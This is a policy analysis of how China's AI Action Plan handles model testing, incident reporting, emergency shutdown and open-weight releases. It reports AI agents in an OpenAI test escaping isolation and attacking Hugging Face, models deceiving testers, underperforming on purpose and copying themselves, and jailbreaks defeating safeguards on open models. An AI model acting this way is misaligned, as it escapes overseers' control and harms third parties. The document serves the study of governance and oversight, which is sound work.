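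Under full mutual recognition, country B would have to admit a model that country A had certified, even if the model had failed B's own tests. If B could refuse whenever its own result differed, recognition would apply only when the two results agreed. As a compromise, a third laboratory could repeat the test using a method fixed in advance, and the stricter result would apply until it finished. This is the cautious option, but it would also let B keep out A's products for months by failing them, and two countries that already restrict each other's technology would each expect the other to do so. Item 12 provides no procedure for handling conflicting results.

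A less ambitious arrangement might avoid the problem. Alvin Wang Graylin's contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a proposal from a conference session on cooperation over advanced AI. Its proponents argued that countries don't need common rules if they share a vocabulary and procedures. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the danger of collisions while remaining adversaries. They thought mutual recognition and shared test suites could make such cooperation last.

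The idea would work fairly well in the example, even without mutual recognition. If A and B only had to publish their results in the same form, as 20 tasks on one attempt and 67 on five, they would have no facts left to dispute, and each could decide which kind of user it worried about. A country with no laboratory would also learn more from the two figures than from a certificate and a refusal.

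Graylin also found support for common testing in Shanghai, where several people he spoke to brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. But they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and Graylin considers that distrust the main obstacle.

### Filing and content tests

The testing that Chinese law requires is done in China and mostly concerns the content that models produce for the public. Kristy Loke, another contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, traces the filing system to interim measures on AI-generated content, part of an approach that began in 2023. She says its focus is prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output.

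The filing system is therefore a real check before release, which the Action Plan doesn't propose for anyone, but it mainly guards against bad content. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. A model that avoids every forbidden political subject could still be good at breaking into computers.

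The industry ministry's new benchmark seems likely to keep much of this emphasis. According to Chen, it will cover 31 specific risks in five categories. The internet regulator's content standards also list 31 risks, so the ministry's centre has probably adopted the same list. The centre plans to combine human oversight with automated stress tests, including fuzzing, which means feeding a system unexpected input to find faults. The aim is to limit made-up answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Jailbreak tests are relevant to severe misuse, since safeguards should block requests for help with weapons, among other things, but they don't measure how much damage the model could help to cause if the safeguards fail.

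Tests of dangerous abilities may come next. In the DigiChina forum after Xi's 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that she expects more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

### Company pledges

Companies have also voluntarily promised to test their models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, collects these promises in a set of safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024. By July 2025, according to Concordia AI, the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE had joined, bringing the total to 22.

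The signatories promise to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The July 2025 version added promises to look more closely at how people might abuse AI where the stakes are high, and to exchange experience of risk assessment with other countries. The promise to exchange experience is the closest the commitments come to item 12.

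In March 2025, CAICT began collecting evidence of how companies keep these promises. By July, its website listed short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them rather generic, with little detail about what individual companies did. The summaries show that Chinese companies test for safety, but not which companies run which tests or whether a failed test has ever delayed a release.

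Voluntary disclosure has been patchy elsewhere too. The Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, sent nine leading developers a survey for its 2026 safety grades. China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with the rules rather than a research priority of their own. Several people he spoke to argued that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving companies with less computing power for tests. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but thorough testing does use the same scarce chips as training.

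*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA, the self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly served to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, but several of its members did, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests ranged from checking for output that might harm China's national image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these evaluations was sometimes unclear, according to the paper.

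A year later, Triolo still saw a network of specialized bodies rather than one central institute. He considers this typical of how Beijing governs strategic technologies and thinks the network is maturing. This arrangement complicates mutual recognition, because a foreign government would first have to work out which body has the authority to sign.

### Shanghai AI Lab's tests of 18 models

The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks appeared at the same conference as the Action Plan. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers of general-purpose models, and the lab published a technical report with its test results.

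The framework analyses each danger in three parts: the environment in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the harm possible. In one of the cyberattack tests, the threat is a moderately skilled criminal who uses an AI agent to attack known weaknesses faster, and the abilities include coding, reasoning and knowledge of computer security. The framework derives two kinds of threshold from this analysis. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning based on a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome.

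The thresholds divide models into three zones. Developers can release green models as usual, with continued monitoring. They should release yellow models only in a controlled way and with stronger safeguards. For red models, they should suspend development, release or both until they have dealt with the risk. This is much more specific than anything in item 10, but it is voluntary.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers. Thirteen were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those with disclosed sizes ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The lab chose a mix of older and newer versions, and of ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It tested the closed models as finished products, only through the developers' public interfaces.

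In one of the hacking tests, each model controlled an isolated computer with security tools and an open internet connection. It had to break into practice systems and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The 40 tasks came from CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises. Ten other experiments covered the remaining dangers.

| Danger | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
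| Cyberattacks | Find hidden flags; carry out an attack without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical harm | Correct laboratory procedures; answer or refuse dangerous questions | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Manipulation | Change the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Deception | Stay honest under pressure; avoid underperforming on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
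| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursue the assigned goal without secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-copying | Install a working copy of themselves on other machines | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Commit fraud together with other AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but this is limited reassurance because the five closed models did not include the strongest ones on sale at the time. The lab tested OpenAI's o4-mini but not o3, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4. The biological and chemical result is also uncertain, and the lab wrote that it would need more detailed study to go further. It also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

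Testing ended on 10 July 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five of the original seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical harm and collusion. It adds harder hacking scenarios and examines the "mis-evolution" of agents, the ways they can go wrong as they extend their own memory and tools. In the same month, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a separate suite of tests for frontier risks.

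### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI set up the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track whether the risks from AI models are growing, which a single round of tests can't show. The platform tests models from 15 leading developers around the world and publishes periodic reports. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores each model's abilities and safety, and publishes a risk index for each area.

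*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its first report, shows that in the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises that Shanghai AI Lab also used, rose from 25 to 40.

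Safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. Reasoning models were far more capable than the others but about equally safe, which made them riskier overall. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, except for loss of control. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, but their safety scores on biology were notably lower.

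Only four models scored above 80 on a 100-point honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. These results are the most relevant to loss of control, because a model that misrepresents its abilities can mislead the people testing it.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference in July. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may measure risk differently, so the increase may not be directly comparable with the 2025 percentages, but a rise that large is hard to attribute to a change in method alone.

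Much of this work depends on very few people. Concordia AI helped write Shanghai AI Lab's framework, contributed staff to the technical report and runs the monitor. In November 2026 it also published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the Chinese developer Z.AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, and it cannot compel companies to do anything.

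### What came of the plan's testing provisions

The Chinese state runs the filing system and is building the industry ministry's benchmark. It is also involved in the CAICT commitments, through a think tank it controls, and supports Shanghai AI Lab. It does not run Concordia AI's monitor, which was the most regular source of Chinese data on severe risks.

Little of this testing can have come from the Action Plan. The filing system and the company commitments predate the plan, and Shanghai AI Lab finished its tests 16 days before it appeared. Concordia AI said it created its monitor because standardized, independent data on AI risks were lacking. According to Chen, the ministry's centre created its benchmark because existing frameworks had failings. Neither explanation mentions the plan. However, the benchmark fits item 10's call to "build" a testing system, and Chinese officials could reasonably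 present it as a result of the plan.

No mutual recognition platform appears to have existed by late 2026. The conference that July would have been the natural place to announce one. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富, 2026) lists the conference's main outcomes as a framework for industrial AI, initiatives on trust between AI agents, an ethics plan, and pledges of training and cooperation. The 29 countries that founded WAICO the same week gave it the aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This aim allows for joint testing but does not commit WAICO to it.

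The experts whom Graylin heard at the same conference discussed mutual recognition as something yet to be created. Four days before the conference opened, the ministry's centre was still looking for companies and experts to help build a national benchmark, so China would have had no finished one to bring to such a platform.

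## Threat information, emergency response and tracing of AI services

The remaining three tools in item 10 of the Action Plan are threat information sharing, emergency response, and the tracing of AI services. They are mostly for dealing with problems that tests miss. The English version covers all three in fewer than forty words.

During an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that they reached the open internet and that 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Better tracing would have identified the source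 sooner, and a channel for sharing threat information would have let other companies check whether they were targets too.

### What the two versions call for

The Chinese text on Huanqiu calls for 推进威胁信息共享和应急处置机制建设, literally "promote the building of mechanisms for sharing threat information and for emergency handling". The official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promotes "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response", which leaves out the word "mechanism" (*jizhi*, 机制). A mechanism is a standing arrangement with members and procedures, so an observer can check whether one exists. Under the English wording, even a conference talk could count as sharing information.

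Even in the Chinese version, the verb is "promote", so the clause calls only for effort. It also doesn't specify who would share information with whom. Concordia AI listed the clause as a "global framework" for threat information, but neither version has the word "global" there. A country could satisfy the clause with a purely domestic arrangement.

The emergency clause seems to be a shortened version of Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Item 10 includes emergency response but omits monitoring and early warning, which operate before anyone is hurt. Xi mentioned both again in a July 2026 speech.

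The plan uses a weaker verb, "explore", for tracing. The Chinese text refers to a *zhidu* (制度), a set of rules or an institution, whereas the English "traceability management systems" could be read as meaning software. The stated purpose is to prevent misuse and abuse, but neither version specifies whether to trace a model's output, its user or the model itself.

### Threat information

Threat information is most useful before an accident. If a company discovers a new jailbreak, its competitors and the hospitals and banks that use the models need to know quickly. An effective reporting system would have to list the kinds of discovery that companies must report, name an office to receive the reports and set a deadline for passing them on. It would also have to protect companies that come forward. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does this by not treating a report of a serious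 incident as an admission of wrongdoing.

China has parts of such an arrangement at home. The 2026 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the response early that year when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or "core production data". The industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about malicious takeover. Central regulators restricted the agent in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance advised users to monitor it in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

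The authorities responded fairly quickly to a new kind of product, but their warnings went to users. The episode doesn't show that developers must tell the authorities, or one another, about dangers they find in their own models. In the United States, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. None of these companies is Chinese.

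### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies quickly notify a government agency when they discover an incident. The agency would coordinate containment if the company couldn't manage it alone. Nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens already have similar requirements for rapid notification.

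Several governments and standards bodies have put numbers or grades on that duty.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
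| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| China's national emergency plan | Any emergency that may become a major one | Immediately |
| TC260's emergency guide | Incident at level 3 or above | Immediately |
| Action Plan, item 10 | Nothing | None |

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, adopted its guide to emergencies in generative AI services on 15 September 2025. The first draft dates from December 2024, so the guide did not originate with the Action Plan. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarizes its four phases: preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. Under the guide, companies should set up an incident response team, hold drills, maintain keyword libraries and arrange automatic alerts. If the guide follows the usual Chinese numbering,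 in which level 1 is the most serious of four, immediate reporting applies to all but the mildest incidents.

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). An incident's severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on the business losses. These criteria work better for a chatbot that leaks medical records than for a model that deceives its developer but has not yet caused financial losses.

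California's law covers that second case. Perez quotes its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident even if nobody has been harmed. For loss of control, that requirement matters more than whether the deadline is one day or three, because the early signs are likely to be near misses.

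China also has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. 网络安全事件分级指南, a grading guide that apparently accompanied a 2023 draft of these rules, sets numerical thresholds. An incident gets the top grade if, for example, it completely shuts down critical infrastructure for more than six hours, exposes the personal information of more than 100 million people or causes direct losses above 100 million yuan. All the criteria for that grade measure damage or disruption, and none mentions AI.

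### AI in the national emergency plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued China's current National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. AI appears in it once, as "AI safety" (人工智能安全), the last entry in a long list of things for local authorities and government departments to monitor. Zhang and colleagues point out that the list also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

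That interpretation reads a lot into one entry in a list that also includes plant pests, food safety and unusual movements in financial markets. More importantly, AI does not appear in the plan's four classes of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. An AI emergency would have to be classed under one of these, and the harm it caused would determine who took charge. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office coordinates the response to incidents involving networks and data, but the National Health Commission would lead if someone used a model to make a pathogen. If a crisis involved both kinds of incident, each body might see only its own part.

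In other respects the plan would suit AI rather well. An organization involved in an emergency must act at once to contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities, and officials may not delay or suppress reports. The authorities should raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. After the most serious emergencies, a central investigation must establish the causes and publish its findings.

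AI has no dedicated plan beneath this general one. The industry ministry already has an emergency plan for data security incidents in its sector, which defines an incident, sets four grades and puts a named leadership group in charge. A similar plan for AI would resolve most of the questions that item 10 leaves open, and the ministry could write one without an international agreement.

### Who may switch a system off

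Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, mainly laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI. Two of the seven are Chinese, so China is ahead of most countries on this point.

Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, regulators may order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, go further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the records. Regulators can also order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. Perez found no other instrument in force with even a partial rule on what to preserve when a system stops, although investigators would need those records to find out what went wrong.

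These powers apply to a service, however, and the model behind it can keep running. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent:

- the model itself
- the agent's connections to other tools and services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

An agent can be stopped at several places, but different companies often control them, and a stop at one may leave the others working. If a Chinese regulator suspended a chatbot because its model had begun copying itself to other machines, the copies would keep running. No instrument that Perez surveyed provides for stopping an agent at several of these places at once.

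Stopping a harmful AI system requires technical means as well as legal authority. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 recorded cases of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Item 10 addresses neither gap, because an emergency-handling mechanism need not include anyone with the power or the means to switch a system off.

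### Labels and logs

China's tracing is most developed for AI-generated content. Labelling rules and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard covers explicit labels that people can see and implicit labels that software can read, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). Other Chinese standards require careful labelling of training data, but CSET's *Translation Snapshot* says it is unclear how closely companies will follow them as they rush to build new models.

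Labels help people recognize a fake video and may help investigators find the service that produced it. They would not have helped Hugging Face, because its attackers sent commands rather than videos. A label also wouldn't help if a criminal hand-copied a model's instructions for making a poison.

To trace agents' actions, developers and cloud companies would have to keep logs that connect each agent to an accountable person or company. Someone would need a legal right to inspect the logs quickly, and that right would need limits, since complete records of what people ask an AI are also a powerful surveillance tool. The Action Plan calls for privacy elsewhere but doesn't relate it to tracing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organization, assessed 24 countries and found that about a third had reasonably stable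 arrangements for controlling agents' permissions, assigning responsibility and tracing.

Tracing rules also need consequences for those who break them. California requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the provider's system so that it can no longer add the required labels. According to Perez, China's labelling measures contain no comparable power to stop a service.

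### Reporting across borders

Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead. The company could have reported the attack to Chinese regulators and closed its own systems. But the regulators would have had no agreed office in the United States to call, and for as long as four days they might reasonably have suspected the American government of the attack.

When the Action Plan appeared, Concordia AI ran a workshop in Shanghai, alongside the conference, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its five partners were the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua University centres. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organizations in Asia, Europe and the Americas. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Concordia AI's account lists no government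 officials among the participants and reports no agreed outcome. The workshop let people who might advise governments in a crisis meet each other, but it did not set up a communication channel.

As of late 2026, China and other countries appear to have had no standing channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, although China had opened an AI dialogue with another government in May. The closest thing to a common procedure was a draft at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. China's industry ministry, Chinese companies and a South Korean university submitted ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) for a meeting that September. Common guidelines would help countries describe incidents in the same terms but would not oblige them to contact each other about incidents.

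China's official statements had advanced further than its practice. The chair's statement at the July 2026 conference called for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", which is more explicit than item 10 about the need to work across borders. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference reported that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for notifying others of risks and holding joint exercises. It recommended learning from public health, where the World Health Organization had run a multinational emergency exercise in April.

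The gap also exists outside China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 105 findings on serious incident reporting, 78 of which confirmed that no rule existed. Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and only two on reporting incidents.

### Whether emergency response restrains anyone

A power to stop AI in an emergency restrains the companies that run it, and governments can use such a power before any harm occurs. Under China's national emergency plan, the authorities may suspend business, production or transport once they have issued a warning, before the emergency begins. In June 2026 the American government used an export-control order to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, three days after the company had released one of them to the public. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both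 models from everyone, while arguing that no harm had been shown.

Both powers apply only once there is something to stop. Neither they nor item 10 require a developer to meet a safety condition before training a model. Zhang and colleagues compare the difference to fire safety, where building codes prevent fires and fire escapes limit the losses. They argue that China's emergency system has room for both, because its first phase is prevention. They propose requiring developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what protections they will add at each threshold. This would make emergency preparedness a restraint on development. TC260's guide instead fills the first phase with response teams, training and keyword libraries.

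According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), switching off an AI that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple, but one that has spread to personal computers would be much harder to shut down and might be effectively impossible to track. An emergency response that begins after such a system has escaped may be too late to shut it down.

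## Open-source AI: wide sharing with security rules

Item 5 of the Action Plan calls for more open sharing of AI technology, under some safety rules. A company that publishes a model's weights deliberately spreads the model to computers it doesn't control. Chinese companies have a particular stake in open sharing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) finds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (Zhipu), Kimi K3 from Moonshot, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

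### Item 5 clause by clause

The item opens with a general call for dialogue on AI governance, then calls for "cross-border open-source communities and secure, reliable open-source platforms", in the English translation by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Communities are loose groups of programmers who improve shared software, and platforms are sites, such as Hugging Face, where they post and download it. "Secure" translates *anquan*, so a secure platform could be one free of malicious code or one that no foreign government can close.

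The next clauses call for the "open sharing of basic resources", which the item doesn't define. The only examples given are technical documentation and documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. The item doesn't mention weights or training data. Scientific American explains that an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify it, whereas an open-weight release can leave the model's data and history opaque. A company could satisfy the documentation clause by publishing documentation for a closed model.

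Two clauses in the plan introduce rules. One calls for an "open-source compliance system" but doesn't specify what it would enforce, which could be copyright licences, export law or something else. The other would "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". The word "the" suggests that such guidelines already exist, but the plan doesn't identify any. The guidelines would also apply to communities, which mostly adapt models after release, and not to the company that trains a model and decides whether to publish it.

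In most AI policy, a threshold is a level of computing power or danger at which stricter rules begin. Item 5 mentions thresholds only as obstacles to "technological innovation and application", and proposes lowering them. It makes no distinction between a translation model and a model that can break into a power grid.

The last clause calls for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源). "Non-sensitive" is the only word in the 13 items that a government could cite to justify withholding a particular model. The preamble's "safety and controllability" is a general aim, and the limits in item 6 apply to data. But the clause does not prohibit releasing any model, so a company could publish the weights of the most dangerous model in the world without breaching the plan.

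The plan doesn't say who decides what is sensitive. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a developer might worry about criminals, while a commerce ministry might worry about foreign competitors. A bank might want the model published quickly so that its staff could find the flaws first. The United States could even call its advanced chips sensitive "technology resources" and cite the plan to defend the export controls that China objects to.

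### Why a release limits later restraint

Most ways of restraining AI depend on somebody still controlling the model. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard, block a user or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight advanced AI, points out that nobody can recall a published model, and that users can get around its safeguards through jailbreaks or fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

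The safeguards are not hard to defeat. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and got past the safeguards of every one. Some models are also less safe to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in ability, but far behind them in safety.

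The tests a developer runs before release are also weak evidence of what later, modified versions of a model can do. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) counts more than 100,000 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face.

Further training can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from additional training. On a set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 in six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell it, and its software for the additional training is also open-source, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* (2026). An outsider could therefore have tried to make the same improvement, and no test of GLM-5.2 before its release would have measured the result. Few outsiders have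 the computing power and practice tasks to do this, but a foreign intelligence service might.

Open releases also reduce how long limits on closed models can delay misuse. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If OpenAI withheld a model because of its hacking ability, a criminal might be able to download a similar one about half a year later.

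### What openness offers in return

Open weights have some advantages for safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that independent researchers can study and stress-test such models directly. The Waterloo tests depended on this access, since only the developer of a closed model can alter its weights to test how well its safeguards hold.

Defenders sometimes need open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers.

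Low prices are a simpler attraction. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. When Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026 after an American export order, a hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers would have been unaffected. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks says that whether data goes to China depends on who owns and operates the server. An American company can therefore run a Chinese model without sending its data abroad, though this does not prevent misuse of the model.

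The case for open-source AI is strong for poorer countries, but it has limits. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Cheung and Wang describe quick uptake across Africa and Latin America. However, Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A poor country may be free to download GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, but lack the hardware to run it.

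Countries that adopt Chinese models to escape dependence on American companies could also end up with Chinese rules. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and approves of it.

Most of these benefits don't depend on immediately publishing the models with the most dangerous skills. A clinic or a small software firm needs a good, cheap model, and one from six months ago is often good enough. Cybersecurity is an exception, because defenders want the same skills that attackers do. The case for openness is very strong for ordinary models and much more open to dispute for the few at the frontier, but item 5 doesn't distinguish between them.

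### Xi's endorsement and the experts' worries

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a growing concern in version 2.0 of TC260's risk framework about the abuse of open-source models. The risk grades in version 3.0 depend partly on where and how widely people use a system, which the developer of an open-weight model can't know before release.

China's diplomatic texts stayed close to item 5. The 2026 cooperation plan encourages countries to jointly build international open-source communities and foster an open-source ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed", according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). "Well-governed" implies at least some oversight, but *Beyond the Binary* had found in February that safety practices for open-weight models still differed greatly between developers and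 countries, and that no standards were commonly adopted. The guidelines that item 5 proposed to "clarify and implement" had evidently not filled this gap.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The day before, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

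Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support. Xi's first point on AI development was about openness, but his second was about risk awareness and "security and controllability". The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 Chinese AI plan, before large language models existed, and covers more than model weights. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In the DigiChina forum on the speech, Kendra Schaefer says many people had expected Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models because rising training costs make closed products more tempting and stronger models are riskier to release. Schaefer thinks Xi put these concerns aside for the chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

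Cheung and Wang offer a more material explanation, which is China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights makes up for some of that gap by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. It also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to run those models. Open weights suit Beijing's idea of security too, because a ministry or an army that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off.

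In September 2026, Concordia AI published a study titled *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* Chinese officials had so far let the releases continue. Webster offers several hypotheses about why, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. Officials are probably confident that surveillance would catch dissidents who used an open model to organize. They may also expect that safeguards against biological misuse, such as removing key information from training data, will be enough. Because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, any extraordinary danger should show up in America first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release.

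That last argument is the weakest, because the gap is narrowing and a block would not affect models that people had already downloaded. An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a different reason not to worry, saying that most people lack the computing power to run the best models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, also has better models. This is a fair point about mass attacks, but it is less reassuring about a small group that needs a model for one attack and can rent servers for a week.

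### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's API and coding tools, according to SemiAnalysis. Axios reports that selected security partners had access to it in controlled environments. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks on safety evaluation and "hardening" the model.

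The company gave the model's hacking skills as its reason. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), it writes that these "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the training. They can't have been a complete surprise, because Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai published these results:

| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws), % | ExploitGym (exploiting flaws), tasks solved in six hours out of 869 | ExploitBench (developing attacks), score |
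|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 39 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 70 | 32.2 |
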